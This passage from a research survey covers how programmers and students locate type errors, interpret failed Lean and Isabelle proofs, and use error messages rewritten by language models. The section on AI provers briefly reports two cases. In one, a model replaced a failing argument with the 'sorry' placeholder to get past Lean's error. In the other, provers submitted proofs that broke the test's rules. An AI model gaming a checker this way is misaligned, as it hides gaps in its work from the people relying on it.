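2. The tool adds a rule that at least one of those three has to go.
3. A second solver finds the cheapest way to obey the rule. Giving up constraint 2 means changing `[]`, at a weight of 1. Giving up constraint 3 means changing `+`, also at a weight of 1. Giving up constraint 4 means changing the whole addition, which weighs more.
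4. The SMT solver confirms that the remaining constraints are consistent.

In a larger program, the check in step 4 might reveal another conflict, which adds a rule and starts another round.

The result is guaranteed to have the lowest total weight of any set of changes that would make the program type-check. The tool can also list every set that ties for the lowest weight, and here `[]` and `+` tie.

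Both repairs give a sensible function. With `0` in place of `[]`, the function adds up a list of numbers. With `@` in place of `+`, it joins a list of lists into one, and `[]` is the right answer for the empty case. A person can tell from the name `sumList` which function the student wanted, but names have no role in the constraints. The solver has proved that the constraints conflict, but it can't determine from them which one the student got wrong, because that depends on what the student intended. Any tool that picks a single location has to guess that intent from something else.

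The weights are one such guess, and Pavlinovic and colleagues show how to add others. In one example, two possible error sources tie. One is a call to a printing function inside a loop function, and the other is the program's only use of that loop function. Programmers rarely define a function and never use it, so the researchers require the program to use every function it defines. This leaves only the printing call, which was the real mistake. They also treat the programmer's annotations as hard constraints, which the 49% figure suggests is a riskier assumption.

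The researchers tested the tool on 356 faulty student programs of up to 397 lines. It found a minimum error source for 98% of them in a time the researchers considered reasonable, though some took a couple of minutes. *On Practical SMT-Based Type Error Localization* (2015) later presented a faster algorithm that cut the time for realistic programs from several minutes to seconds.

To measure accuracy, the researchers chose 20 of the programs at random and used the students' later versions to identify the real mistake in each. The tool found the exact location in nine programs, came close in eight and missed in three. OCaml found it in five, came close in nine and missed in six. The result is promising, but the sample is very small.

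Kopinsky and colleagues rebuilt the tool ten years later under the name Tyro and tested it on programs from their own course. They labelled a random sample of 50 by hand, but discarded eight because they couldn't decide which of several error sources was the most likely. So even people who know the language well, and can read names and comments, sometimes can't tell what a student meant. Tyro found the exact location in 14 of the other 42 programs and OCaml in 11, while Tyro missed completely in four and OCaml in five. Tyro's advantage was much smaller than in the original test.

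The researchers also ran a larger, automatic comparison on 647 programs, using the code the student changed next as the correct answer. Here OCaml did better, matching that answer exactly in 582 programs to Tyro's 454. The researchers attribute this largely to bias, since the students had seen OCaml's messages and so tended to edit where OCaml pointed.

In a sample of the 113 programs where OCaml matched the student's edit exactly and Tyro missed, about 70% had the error in a list of test cases. The course supplied the first case and the students added several more, with whole numbers where decimals belonged or the reverse. All the cases in a list must have the same type. Changing the one supplied case took fewer edits than changing all the others, so Tyro reported the supplied case. OCaml read that case first, so it reported the students' cases.

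In some exercises the supplied case was correct, so OCaml's reading order happened to lead to the right answer. In others the supplied case was wrong, and the student's task was to correct it. A student who followed OCaml's message in those exercises changed the wrong code, but the comparison still counted this as a success for OCaml.

### Learning from students' repairs

Programmers' later fixes may show what they intended when the constraints don't. Seidel and colleagues modified OCaml to save every program that students submitted while working on three homework assignments. They paired each program that had a type error with the same student's next version that passed the type checker, and labelled the expressions that had changed as the mistake. For the student who replaced `[]` with 0, the label went on `[]`. They discarded about 14% of the pairs because the student had rewritten too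 much for the change to look like a repair. This left 5,077 pairs from 102 students in two classes.

A tool called Nate learns from these pairs to predict which expressions a student will change. It describes each expression by 282 numbers, recording features such as whether it is an empty list, what types the compiler has inferred for it and what kind of code surrounds it. Nate first removes everything outside the type error slice, including `t` in `sumList`, then ranks the remaining expressions by how likely each one is to be the mistake. It can distinguish `[]` from `+` if past students were wrong about one more often than the other.

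Only the slice provides a guarantee, because it excludes changes that can't resolve the conflict, while the ranking is a guess based on other people's mistakes. Both affect accuracy. The simplest version of Nate, given only the form of each expression, was right on its first guess 25% of the time. Removing expressions outside the slice raised this to 54%.

For the main test, Nate was trained on one class and tested on the other. Its first guess counted as correct if the student had changed the exact expression it picked.

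| Method | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice from the slice | 30% |
| Mycroft | 40% |
| OCaml | 44% |
| SHErrLoc | 56% |
| Nate, simplest model | 61% |
| Nate, largest neural network | 72% |

The earlier tools Mycroft and SHErrLoc analyse constraints. Mycroft, from *A Practical Framework for Type Inference Error Explanation* (2016), looks for a set of locations where fixes would make the program well-typed. SHErrLoc, by Zhang, Myers and colleagues, also uses the constraints that hold, favouring expressions that take part in many conflicts and few successful checks. With three guesses, Nate's best model included a correct location 91% of the time, compared with 84% for SHErrLoc. Two random guesses from the slice did better than OCaml's single guess, at 47%.

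These students had also been reading OCaml's messages, which should have raised OCaml's score, but it reached only 44%, compared with 90% in Kopinsky's automatic test. The choice of programs may explain much of this gap. Kopinsky and colleagues kept a program only if the student's next version compiled, which probably selects errors that OCaml had located well. Seidel and colleagues followed each student until a version passed. Accuracy figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

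Nate's mistakes show the limits of relying on what other people usually do. One student defined a helper function called `loop` inside a function called `clone`, then called `clone` where `loop` was needed. Nate didn't flag `clone` as the error, apparently because it had learned that programmers usually call the right function. Another student defined a function that took three separate arguments but called it with a single group of three. Nate flagged the group, and many experienced programmers would have changed the calls, but this student changed the definition.

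The researchers also tested whether a correct location helps people. In an exam, 31 students had to explain and repair three faulty programs. Instead of an error message, each program came with an error location, either Nate's, which was correct, or SHErrLoc's, which was wrong. On two of the programs, students with the correct location gave correct answers 5–25% more often. The third showed no visible difference, and none of the results was statistically significant. With at most 16 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, the difference between right and wrong locations was less clear than one might expect.

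### Running the faulty program

A different remedy is to show the failure happening. OCaml refuses to run a program with a type error, so beginners never see what would have gone wrong. Seidel, Jhala and Weimer (2016), in *Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)*, built a tool called Nanomaly that runs such a program anyway and looks for an input that can serve as a witness. For `sumList`, it produces a run like this one:

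```
sumList [1; 2]
1 + sumList [2]
1 + (2 + sumList [])
1 + (2 + [])
```

The run stops at `2 + []` because `+` can't add a number to a list. This is the same correct line that OCaml reports, so a trace is also biased in where it locates the error. But the trace also shows that the `[]` came from `sumList []`, which leads the reader back to line 3.

Choosing the input is difficult because almost any function fails when given the wrong kind of value, and that failure would give no information about the mistake. Nanomaly therefore starts with a placeholder and fills it in only as far as running the program requires. When `sumList` reaches `match`, the placeholder has to become a list, but its elements can remain unknown. When the function reaches `+`, the first element has to become a whole number, and the tool picks one at random.

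The researchers prove that this makes a witness general. If the tool finds one, then for any types assigned to the function's inputs, some values of those types will make the function fail. This rules out the objection that the tool chose an unsuitable input. The proof doesn't establish which line is wrong, or guarantee that a witness exists or that the tool will find one.

Nanomaly found a problem it could demonstrate in about 85% of more than 4,500 student programs, usually in under a second. Most of the problems were type errors, and a few were undefined names or endless recursion. The researchers examined a sample of the remaining programs and found that many couldn't fail when run. One program looked up a value in a table of strings and gave an empty list as the default. OCaml rejected the mixture of types, but the value was in the table, so the program would never have used the default.

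A full run can be long, so the tool first shows only function calls and the values they return. Shown this way, half the traces had four steps or fewer, and over 80% had ten or fewer.

In another exam, 60 students explained and repaired four faulty programs, including `sumList`, using either OCaml's message or Nanomaly's trace for each. Students with the trace gave correct answers 10–30% more often on every program, for both explanations and repairs. Only two of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, both for a function that joins lists. The consistent direction of the results is encouraging, although an exam can't show whether students also repaired the programs faster. Some proof assistants similarly search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture.

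The traces were also useful for locating mistakes. The researchers counted the expression where the run stopped, and the expressions that had produced its values, as Nanomaly's answer. In about 70% of 1,759 programs, this answer included something the student later changed, 21 percentage points more often than OCaml's report did. The comparison somewhat favours Nanomaly, because it typically named two locations and OCaml can name only one.

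### Finding the mistake without being able to fix it

Traits in Rust make such errors even harder to explain. A trait is a set of operations that a type can support, and a library function can require its arguments to have a particular trait. One trait may depend on others, so the compiler has to search through a tree of requirements, sometimes with several ways to satisfy each one.

Gray and colleagues give an example from Bevy, a library for writing games. A programmer writes a function that takes a `Timer`, but Bevy requires the wrapped form `ResMut<Timer>`. The compiler reports that the function "does not describe a valid system configuration". The programmer needs to know that `Timer` lacks a trait called `SystemParam`. The compiler found this during its search but left it out of the message, because there were two ways to satisfy the requirement above it and the compiler reports only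 that requirement. Including everything could make a message too long to be useful. The researchers estimate that a complete message for another fairly simple error could easily exceed 100 lines.

They built Argus, an interactive debugger that lets the programmer open and close parts of the tree. It starts from the most specific requirements that failed and ranks them by how much work each would probably take to satisfy. Like the weights that Pavlinovic and colleagues used, this order is a guess that the easiest repair is the right one. Argus ranked the root cause first in all 17 difficult programs tested from an earlier collection. The researchers had identified the root causes themselves and had left out two other programs because their purpose was unclear.

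They then tested Argus with 25 Rust programmers, who had a median of three years' experience with the language. Each programmer did four tasks, two with Argus and two without, with ten minutes per task. They could use any other resource, including AI assistants.

| | With Argus | Without Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | 84% | 38% |
| Median time to find it | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 58 s |
| Fixed the fault | 50% | 32% |
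| Median time to fix it | 8 min 7 s | 10 min (the limit) |

The improvement in finding faults is large and statistically very clear, but the improvement in fixing them is smaller and less certain. For fixing, a simple test gave p = 0.07, while a model that allowed for differences between participants gave p = 0.03. The researchers also designed the tasks to resemble the examples that had inspired Argus, although they took the types of error from problems other people had reported.

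Part of Argus's benefit probably comes from its format. Very few participants read the compiler's full message, most of which didn't fit in the editor's popup. Barik's participants did read their messages, but those were usually a single line. However, some people felt overwhelmed by Argus's tree and spent time on requirements unrelated to the fault.

Participants who found the fault without Argus nearly always fixed it, but about two in five of those who found it with Argus didn't. Some may have run out of time. Others may not have understood the fault well enough to repair it, because a programmer can know that `Timer` lacks `SystemParam` without knowing what to write instead. Argus can list the types that have the trait, but Bevy provides about 30 of them, and choosing the right one requires knowing how the library works and what the program is supposed to do.

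## Failed proofs in proof assistants

A type checker rejects a program because it has found a rule that the program breaks, but a proof assistant can reject a proof without finding anything wrong with the theorem. The error message is often the same whether the theorem is true and the proof is unfinished, or the theorem is false and further work on the proof would be wasted.

### One failed proof in Lean

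Here is a short theorem in Lean with an attempted proof.

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x ≤ y) (h₂ : y ≤ 5) : x < 5 := by
  linarith
```

The first line states that if `x` and `y` are real numbers, `x` is at most `y`, and `y` is at most 5, then `x` is less than 5. The labels `h₁` and `h₂` name the two assumptions. The proof starts after `by` and consists of a single tactic, which is a command that advances the proof. `linarith` tries to prove an inequality by scaling and adding up the inequalities it already has. Here it fails, with a message like this one (details vary between versions):

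```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
x y : ℝ
h₁ : x ≤ y
h₂ : y ≤ 5
a✝ : x ≥ 5
⊢ False
```

The first line reports the failure and names the tactic. The rest is the proof state when the tactic failed. It lists the available variables and assumptions, then the symbol `⊢` followed by the goal, which is what remains to be proved.

The goal is now `False` because `linarith` works by contradiction. It added the opposite of the original goal, `x ≥ 5`, to the list of hypotheses under the generated name `a✝`. Then it tried to combine the inequalities into something impossible, such as 0 < 0.

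A reader can therefore check whether all the listed assumptions could be true together. They are all true when `x` and `y` are both 5, so the theorem is false, and its author probably meant `x ≤ 5`. The message contains everything needed to work this out, but it has no cause statement, next step or witness, so the reader has to find the value 5 without help.

### What a failure can mean

Three different mistakes can produce the same first line.

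| What went wrong | Example | Lean's report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | `x < 5`, as above | `linarith` failed | Change the statement |
| An earlier step was wrong | `x < 5 ∨ x = 5`, after choosing the left half | `linarith` failed | Undo the choice |
| A lemma is missing | `0 ≤ x ^ 2` | `linarith` failed | Supply the lemma |
| The search took too long | Any large search | Timeout | Split the proof up or raise the limit |

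The theorem in the second row, where `∨` means "or", is true under the same two assumptions as before. But a proof that begins with the tactic `left` must then prove the first alternative, `x < 5`, which is the false goal from the first example. Lean detects the failure at `linarith`, but the error comes from `left` on the line above.

The theorem in the third row is also true. `linarith` treats `x ^ 2` as an unknown number, and nothing in the proof state rules out a negative value. The proof succeeds once the author passes the tactic `sq_nonneg`, the library lemma that squares are never negative.

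Lean also reports simpler errors, such as a misspelled lemma name or a term of the wrong type. These resemble compiler errors, and a user can't tell from them whether the theorem is true.

An expert can sometimes infer more from a failure. For linear inequalities between real numbers, `linarith` finds a contradiction whenever there is one, so its failure on the first example implies that the assumptions are consistent. Its failure on `x ^ 2` doesn't imply this, because that term isn't linear. Better engineering can't remove this ambiguity entirely, because no program can decide every statement of arithmetic.

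### Searching for a counterexample

A tool can also search for evidence that the statement is false. In *Nitpick*, Blanchette and Nipkow report anecdotal evidence that most "theorems" don't hold when first entered into a proof assistant, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. Isabelle, another proof assistant, therefore includes Quickcheck and Nitpick, which search for counterexamples, as well as Sledgehammer, which searches for a proof using external provers (Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*).

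Quickcheck turns the statement into a program and runs it on test values. The original version picked the values at random, and later versions also try small values systematically. This is fast, but it only works if a computer can execute the statement, which it usually can't when a larger formula contains a claim about all natural numbers.

Nitpick doesn't need to execute the statement. It proceeds roughly as follows:

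1. It negates the statement, so that anything satisfying the result is a counterexample.
2. It picks a small size for each type of object involved, for example two guests and one room.
3. It translates the problem into relations between these few objects, and a program called Kodkod turns the relations into a large set of yes-or-no conditions.
4. A satisfiability solver looks for values that meet all the conditions. If there are none, Nitpick tries other sizes.

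If the statement has a finite counterexample, this procedure eventually finds it, unless time or memory runs out. This often happens because the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of objects. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 functions from one set of five objects to another, and 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, between sets of eight.

Nitpick handles an infinite type such as the natural numbers by keeping only the values below some limit and treating larger ones as undefined. It can still refute a claim about every number by finding one that fails, but it can't refute a claim that some number exists, because that number might lie beyond the limit. If the limit is 6, for example, Nitpick finds no number whose square is 49 because 7 is outside its range. In such cases it can fall back on a mode that ignores the larger numbers, and it labels the results "potential" counterexamples.

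A genuine counterexample can reveal a mistake outside the theorem itself. Blanchette and Nipkow planted a bug in a set of rules meant to keep private data from leaking into public variables. The faulty rule for two commands in sequence checked only the first. Nitpick's counterexample was a program that does nothing, then sets a public variable to the result of comparing it with itself. The variable changes from false to true, although the rules class the program as one that changes only private variables. Because the assignment is the second command, it leads the reader to the check that the rule omits.

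Blanchette and Nipkow measured how often the tools succeed by altering true theorems from 20 Isabelle theories (collections of definitions and theorems), for instance by swapping arguments. They made 200 altered statements per theory, nearly all false, and gave each tool ten seconds per statement. The table shows only genuine counterexamples, for some of the theories.

| Theory | Quickcheck, of the statements it could execute | Nitpick, of all 200 |
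|---|---|---|
| Division | 134 of 184 | 141 |
| Functions | 5 of 9 | 163 |
| Topology | 0 of 0 | 139 |
| Huffman coding | 84 of 160 | 119 |
| Maclaurin series | 43 of 62 | 26 |
| Ordinal numbers | 0 of 66 | 12 |
| All 20 theories | 664 of 1,127 (59%) | 2,166 of 4,000 (54%) |

The totals are sums over the results for each theory. The paper's text mentions 3,200 statements, but 200 from each of 20 theories would be 4,000. Quickcheck did about as well as Nitpick on the statements it could run on, but those were little more than a quarter of the total. Nitpick did badly on real numbers and complicated sets. Nitpick also gave 154 potential counterexamples, and there is no easy way to tell how many are genuine.

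These rates may not carry over to people's own mistakes, because someone who forgets an assumption produces a different kind of false statement from a program that swaps arguments. The researchers would have preferred to test the tools on a collection of real non-theorems, but they had none. Still, in many cases where a prover would report only that it found no proof, the tools can show that the statement is false. Nitpick also found counterexamples to five formulas that two other provers had supposedly proved, which exposed three bugs in those provers.

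### When the solver answers "unknown"

The same ambiguity arises with program verifiers. In *QED at Large*, a survey of how people build large machine-checked proofs, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) reserve the term "proof assistant" for tools that produce a proof which a small, trusted program can recheck. They class Dafny separately, as a program verifier. A Dafny programmer states what each piece of code should do, and the verifier turns this into logical conditions for an SMT solver, the kind of solver Pavlinovic and colleagues used to locate type errors.

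Dafny uses the solver to check whether a condition could fail. If the solver proves that it can't, the code is verified. Otherwise the solver may find values for which the condition fails, or it may return "unknown" because it ran out of time or couldn't handle the formula. An "unknown" can come with candidate values that the solver hasn't confirmed.

Even confirmed values may not correspond to anything the program does. Suppose `n` is a natural number.

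```
var i := 0;
while i < n
{
  i := i + 1;
}
assert i == n;
```

The assertion always holds, but Dafny can't prove it. To verify code after a loop, Dafny can use only the fact that the loop has stopped and any invariants the programmer has stated, which are conditions that hold on every pass. Without an invariant, it can establish only that `i` is at least `n`. A counterexample might set `n` to 3 and `i` to 7, a state the program can never reach. The right fix is to add the invariant `i <= n`. The impossible values are a good clue to the missing invariant for a programmer who understands this limit, but one who takes them literally may look for a bug in correct code.

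The rate at which Nitpick finds counterexamples doesn't measure how much they help the reader, and Blanchette and Nipkow didn't test whether Nitpick's users repaired their statements more often or faster. There is some evidence from type errors that counterexamples help, since students given Nanomaly's trace of a failing run tended to do better than those given OCaml's message. But Nanomaly's traces show a real run of the student's program, so this result is weak evidence about counterexamples that might be spurious.

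### What users make of the messages

The proof state is useful only if the reader can tell which step produced it. In SSReflect, a compact proof language for Rocq (then called Coq), one line can chain many steps. *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and Sergey, 2024) reports that when one of the steps fails, Rocq marks the whole line as an error and shows the proof state only before and after the chain, so users have to split the line repeatedly until they find the bad step.

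Their own version for Lean, LeanSSR, can show the state before and after each step. It also highlights errors more precisely. For example, a proof by induction on the natural numbers has two cases. If a user writes `[| | m]`, which provides for three, LeanSSR highlights only that pattern. The researchers used the tool to rewrite existing proofs, which became shorter, and they report a better experience working with it. This doesn't test how much the highlighting helps other people, though it very likely saves them some searching.

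Explaining why a problem matters may also help users repair it. Megdiche, Huch and Stevens (2022), in *A Linter for Isabelle*, surveyed 22 students who had used a tool that warns about bad style in proofs. On a scale from −2 to 2, the students rated the warnings 1.37 on average for communicating the problem and 0.53 for making clear why it mattered. Students who better understood why it mattered tended to report less effort in repairing it (r = −0.48, p = 0.046). The explanations may have made repairs easier, or the problems that were easy to repair may have been easier to understand. The warnings also concerned proofs that already worked, so the result may not apply to failed ones.

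*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari et al., 2026) cites earlier classroom research in which Lean's error messages were insufficient for students. In the system it presents, a student does not need to read or write Lean. The student writes a proof in ordinary language, a language model translates each step into Lean, and Lean checks it. A model then translates any error back into ordinary language. The researchers observed 23 students from a university linear algebra course, who submitted 137 proofs.

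The system sometimes presented its own failure to prove a step as the student's mistake. It rejected only 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully (40 of 1,020), but a proof has many steps, and it marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete. One cause was the missing-lemma problem, since the prover relied on a small library built around the expected solutions and could fail on a valid but unusual approach. Students were good at spotting these false alarms, mainly because they could check a single step themselves, but at least one student followed misleading feedback in the wrong direction.

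When the system was right to reject a step, its message often failed to identify the problem. Experts judged that 61 of 97 messages about individual steps (63%) reflected what was wrong. The same was true of only 3 of 13 messages about why an unfinished proof didn't reach its conclusion. Lean tends to fail on a small detail inside a step that the student regards as obvious, and the translated message is about that detail.

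Hints about the next step did much better, with 11 of 13 judged understandable. The hints came from lemmas that the researchers had matched to the course's marking scheme, so they were already at the level at which students were thinking. That matching may explain the result as much as the choice to offer a next step does.

Students made progress in 52 of 87 revisions, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how they would have done with a different tool or with Lean's original messages. The evaluations of LeanSSR and the Isabelle linter also had no comparison group. None of the three compared how many proofs separate groups repaired when given different versions of a message.

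### How AI provers use Lean's diagnostics

AI provers read far more of Lean's messages than people do. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write a complete Lean proof, read the resulting errors and try again. In each round the model receives the theorem, some similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, its own previous attempt, and Lean's message about that attempt. It doesn't see older attempts or the messages about them.

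The researchers pass on the raw message instead of sorting it into categories, because the names, types and goals in it often determine the repair. They do describe the common kinds of message and what the models typically did next.

| Lean's message | Typical repair |
|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | Add an intermediate lemma or split into cases |
| Tactic failed | Replace automation with explicit steps |
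| Type mismatch | Rewrite the term or add a conversion |
| Unknown name | Correct the name or use another lemma |
| Incomplete induction or case split | Add the missing case |
| Timeout | Shorten the proof or reduce the search |

None of these repairs involves recognizing that the goal is false, even though the paper's sample message ends with a false goal. `linarith` has to derive a contradiction from `x <= y` and `y <= 0`, which are both true when `x` and `y` are 0, so more explicit reasoning can't close the goal. If the theorem itself is true, the model has to go back and find the step that led to the false goal.

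In another example, a model fixed the reported error without getting closer to a proof. On a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the model tried to derive a contradiction from the theorem's own assumptions, and Lean reported a type mismatch inside that argument. In the next round, the model replaced the whole argument with `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a gap. Ma and colleagues reasonably present this as recovering a usable starting point, but the model had not yet proved anything.

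In *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model informally solves a problem written in ordinary language, a second states the result in Lean, and a third tries to prove the statement. If the proof fails, another model reads the attempt and Lean's message and decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. This model is instructed to blame the code when the evidence is unclear, so that difficulty in proving a statement doesn't count as evidence of a wrong answer.

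One problem was to count the functions on a set of six elements that return every element to itself after six applications. The first model misread six applications as seven and answered 1. After the proof failed, the judging model attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the first model solved the problem again and got 396, the correct answer. Misreadings like this caused 4 of the 14 errors that the judging model attributed to the smallest solver's mathematics on the 2026 AIME, an American school competition.

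The mix of errors depends heavily on whether one counts them while the prover is working or in the proofs it submits. Leang and colleagues compared two provers, Leanstral and Codex, on the AIME problems. Leanstral runs Lean many times while working on a proof, so they could record errors at both stages. For Codex, they could record only the errors in submitted proofs.

| Main error | Leanstral, while working | Leanstral, submitted | Codex, submitted |
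|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic failure or unfinished goals | 42.7% | 63.8% | 30.3% |
| Unknown name or misused lemma | 15.2% | – | 15.3% |
| Type mismatch | 6.7% | – | 45.9% |
| Syntax | 8.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Timeout or other resource limit | 5.7% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Forbidden construct | – | 26.8% | – |

Leanstral seems to repair wrong names and types by itself, so its remaining failures are mostly unfinished proofs. More than a quarter of its failed submissions broke the test's rules, which forbid `sorry` and new axioms, among other things.

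A successful check can mislead too, because Lean verifies only the statement it receives. The full system uses another model to compare the Lean statement with the original problem. Without this comparison, the system returned proofs for 11 of the 30 AIME problems, and five of those proofs certified a wrong answer.

Both papers also tested the provers without Lean's feedback. The share of problems solved by the larger OProver model fell by 4.3 to 7.4 percentage points on five benchmarks, such as from 93.3% to 88.4% on school olympiad problems and from 11.3% to 7.0% on Putnam problems. However, the version without feedback also had no chance to revise. It made 32 separate attempts, while the full version made 32 attempts with several rounds each.

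A second experiment fixed the total number of attempts. When that total was at least moderate, the models did best on four of the five benchmarks by using long chains of up to 16 revisions instead of many fresh starts. On the Putnam problems, where any one chain rarely succeeds, the larger model did slightly better with eight rounds per chain (11.3% solved) than with 16 (10.7%).

Leang and colleagues replaced revision of failed proofs with independent new proofs. On the AIME, the number of solved problems fell only from 30 to 29, and the one failure had a wrong original answer, which could not be proved. On the much harder 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the number fell from six out of six to one. But the change removed Lean's message, the previous attempt, and the chance to send a wrong answer back for correction all at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of Lean's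 message.

These experiments are strong evidence that revising failed proofs works, but they don't measure how much the text of Lean's message contributes. A model given only its previous proof and the fact that it failed might find some of the same repairs. To test this, researchers would need to give two groups of runs the same previous attempts and number of rounds, then provide the full message to one group and only a notice of failure to the other.

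## Error messages rewritten by language models

Compilers, type checkers and proof assistants mostly build their messages from templates, so everyone who makes the same kind of mistake gets nearly the same words. A language model can read the faulty program as well as the message, and write an explanation for that program alone. Nobody then has to write a better message for every possible error. C# alone has more than 1,400 messages for syntax errors, according to *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024). But earlier trials of hand-written rewrites gave conflicting results on whether they helped students, so clear explanations from a model won't necessarily lead to more repairs.

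Early evaluations measured the quality of the explanations. According to *Narrowing the Gap* (2025), Leinonen and colleagues found in 2022 that Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, could improve error messages about half the time. Models soon got better. In *dcc --help* (2024), Taylor, Vassar and colleagues added model-written explanations to a C compiler that 2,565 students used, and *Narrowing the Gap* reports that GPT-3.5 could explain 90% of compile errors and 75% of runtime errors. These figures don't measure how many students went on to repair their programs.

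### GCC, an expert and GPT-4

In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) asked 106 students to each fix six faulty C programs. For each program, the researchers randomly assigned the student GCC's own message, a message written by an expert, or an explanation by GPT-4. They measured how long the student took to reach a correct repair (time-to-fix).

GPT-4's explanation beat GCC's message on only one of the six programs, and on another it did worse. The expert's messages did better than both. The paper concludes that they beat GPT-4's on five of the six programs, although only four of those differences were statistically significant. The expert's messages saved the most time on a program with a missing brace. Compilers often detect a missing brace far from its origin, as with the unclosed Python dictionary, so a message from someone who can name the right place helps a lot.

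Another program contained `#const`. In C, a line that starts with `#` is an instruction to the preprocessor, which prepares the program for compilation, but `#const` is not a valid instruction. GCC reports an invalid preprocessing directive, which is accurate but means little to a student who has never heard of directives. GPT-4 explained the problem at length and supplied the corrected code. Students repaired the program faster with the expert's short message.

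A complete correction can help a student less than a short message, even though the student could copy it. The student first has to read the explanation, find the part of the correction that differs from the original program, and decide whether to trust it. When the repair is only a few characters long, these steps can easily take longer than making it. *Narrowing the Gap* also attributes the disappointing result largely to the structure and detail of GPT-4's messages.

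The comparison with the expert is a little unfair to GPT-4 and GCC. The expert wrote for only six programs, and could make sure every message was right and used words a beginner would know. No compiler developer can do this for programs that students haven't written yet. The expert's results are better evidence of how much a good message can help than of a practical alternative to GPT-4.

### Better ratings and an uncertain gain

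*Beyond the Traceback*, by Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, tested two styles of rewritten error message on 103 people recruited online who had some experience of Python. The rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. One style stated the cause and hinted at a repair in at most about 25 words. The other used three to five supportive sentences, beginning with a guess at what the programmer had meant to do. Neither was supposed to contain the corrected code.

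Each participant received one faulty program with either Python's own message or one of the rewrites, and had three attempts to write a repair that passed hidden tests. The researchers had also sorted participants into two skill groups, based on a short quiz and years of experience.

Participants preferred the rewrites to Python's messages. They rated the short ones as clearer, simpler in vocabulary, less mentally demanding and more respectful, and all the differences were statistically significant. The longer rewrites also improved some ratings, though more skilled participants found them wordy. The fix rates are harder to interpret.

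| | Python's message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower skill | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Higher skill | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 35 (60%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the paper stresses the contrast between the ratings and the repairs. But the sample is far too small to show that the rewrites don't help. For the short rewrites, the totals are consistent with a fix rate anywhere from 11 percentage points lower to 34 points higher than with Python's message. A study would need over 250 people in each group to reliably detect a real difference of 11 points. The results make a very large benefit unlikely, such as one that would let nearly everyone repair the program, but they rule out little else.

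Much of the apparent benefit comes from one of the four programs, in which the closing quotation marks of a string on line 17 were incomplete. Python treated the next string's opening marks as the missing closing ones, mismatched every later pair, and reported an unterminated string on line 36. The model had been prompted to work out the line number from the code instead of copying it from the message, and its rewrites gave the right line. Three of the 9 participants who saw Python's message repaired this program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite. On the other three programs, the repair rates were 69% with Python's message and 75% with a rewrite.

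Splitting a small sample this way is risky, and all three of the less skilled participants who saw the short rewrite of this error failed anyway. But the pattern fits the missing-brace result. In both cases, the better message seems to have helped most where the original pointed to the wrong place. A model that only rephrases such a message will still point the reader to the wrong line.

### Fewer attempts, but not always less time

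The best evidence that model-written messages help comes from a much larger experiment. *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024) randomly varied the messages that 8,762 students from 146 countries saw in an online programming course. Students who saw messages written by a GPT model repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than students who saw standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it. The GPT messages also did better than the other improved messages tested, including one that drew on the course's discussion forum. Because so many students were randomly assigned, chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences.

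This doesn't necessarily contradict what Santos and Becker found, because they measured time and Wang and colleagues counted attempts. A student who spends two minutes reading a careful explanation may get the repair right first time, while another makes three quick guesses in the same two minutes, so the explanation saves two attempts but no time.

*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied a web development course that used three models in turn. While the course used o3-mini, students who received a list of the problems in their code needed fewer attempts and less time to reach a correct solution than those who received only the automatic grader's messages. With the later GPT-5-mini, they needed fewer attempts but more time. Students had to opt in to the GPT-5-mini feedback, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Whether feedback makes repair easier therefore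 depends partly on whether one counts attempts or time. For students, fewer failed attempts may be worth the extra time, but a professional programmer who can recompile in a second might prefer to finish sooner.

The course later switched to GPT-5.5, the strongest model in any of these trials. After a failed first attempt, students who received a list of problems were more likely to get the next submission right than students without feedback, but the result for feedback on a single problem was unclear. Only 227 submissions in this comparison came with GPT-5.5 feedback, and there was again no random assignment, so we can't yet tell from these trials how much a stronger model improves the result. In all three periods, students with and without feedback were about equally likely to solve an exercise eventually. Most did, which left little room for improvement.

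### What the model should put in the message

An earlier experiment by the same group compared messages with different contents. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026) randomly gave each student, on each exercise, either GPT-4o feedback in one of three formats or no model-written feedback. All students also saw the errors from the automatic tests. The table shows the estimated change compared with no model-written feedback, among exercises that students solved within 30 minutes.

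| What the feedback contained | Time to solve | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three problems, each with a fix and a reason | −11% | −16% |
| One problem, with a fix and a reason | −19% | −9% |
| Up to three problems, with no fixes | −18% | −18% |

All three formats helped, but the one with the most content saved the least time. Leaving out the fixes didn't seem to do any harm. This somewhat supports Marceau and colleagues' view that messages for beginners should not propose solutions, although no format was clearly best for the students with less than three years' experience.

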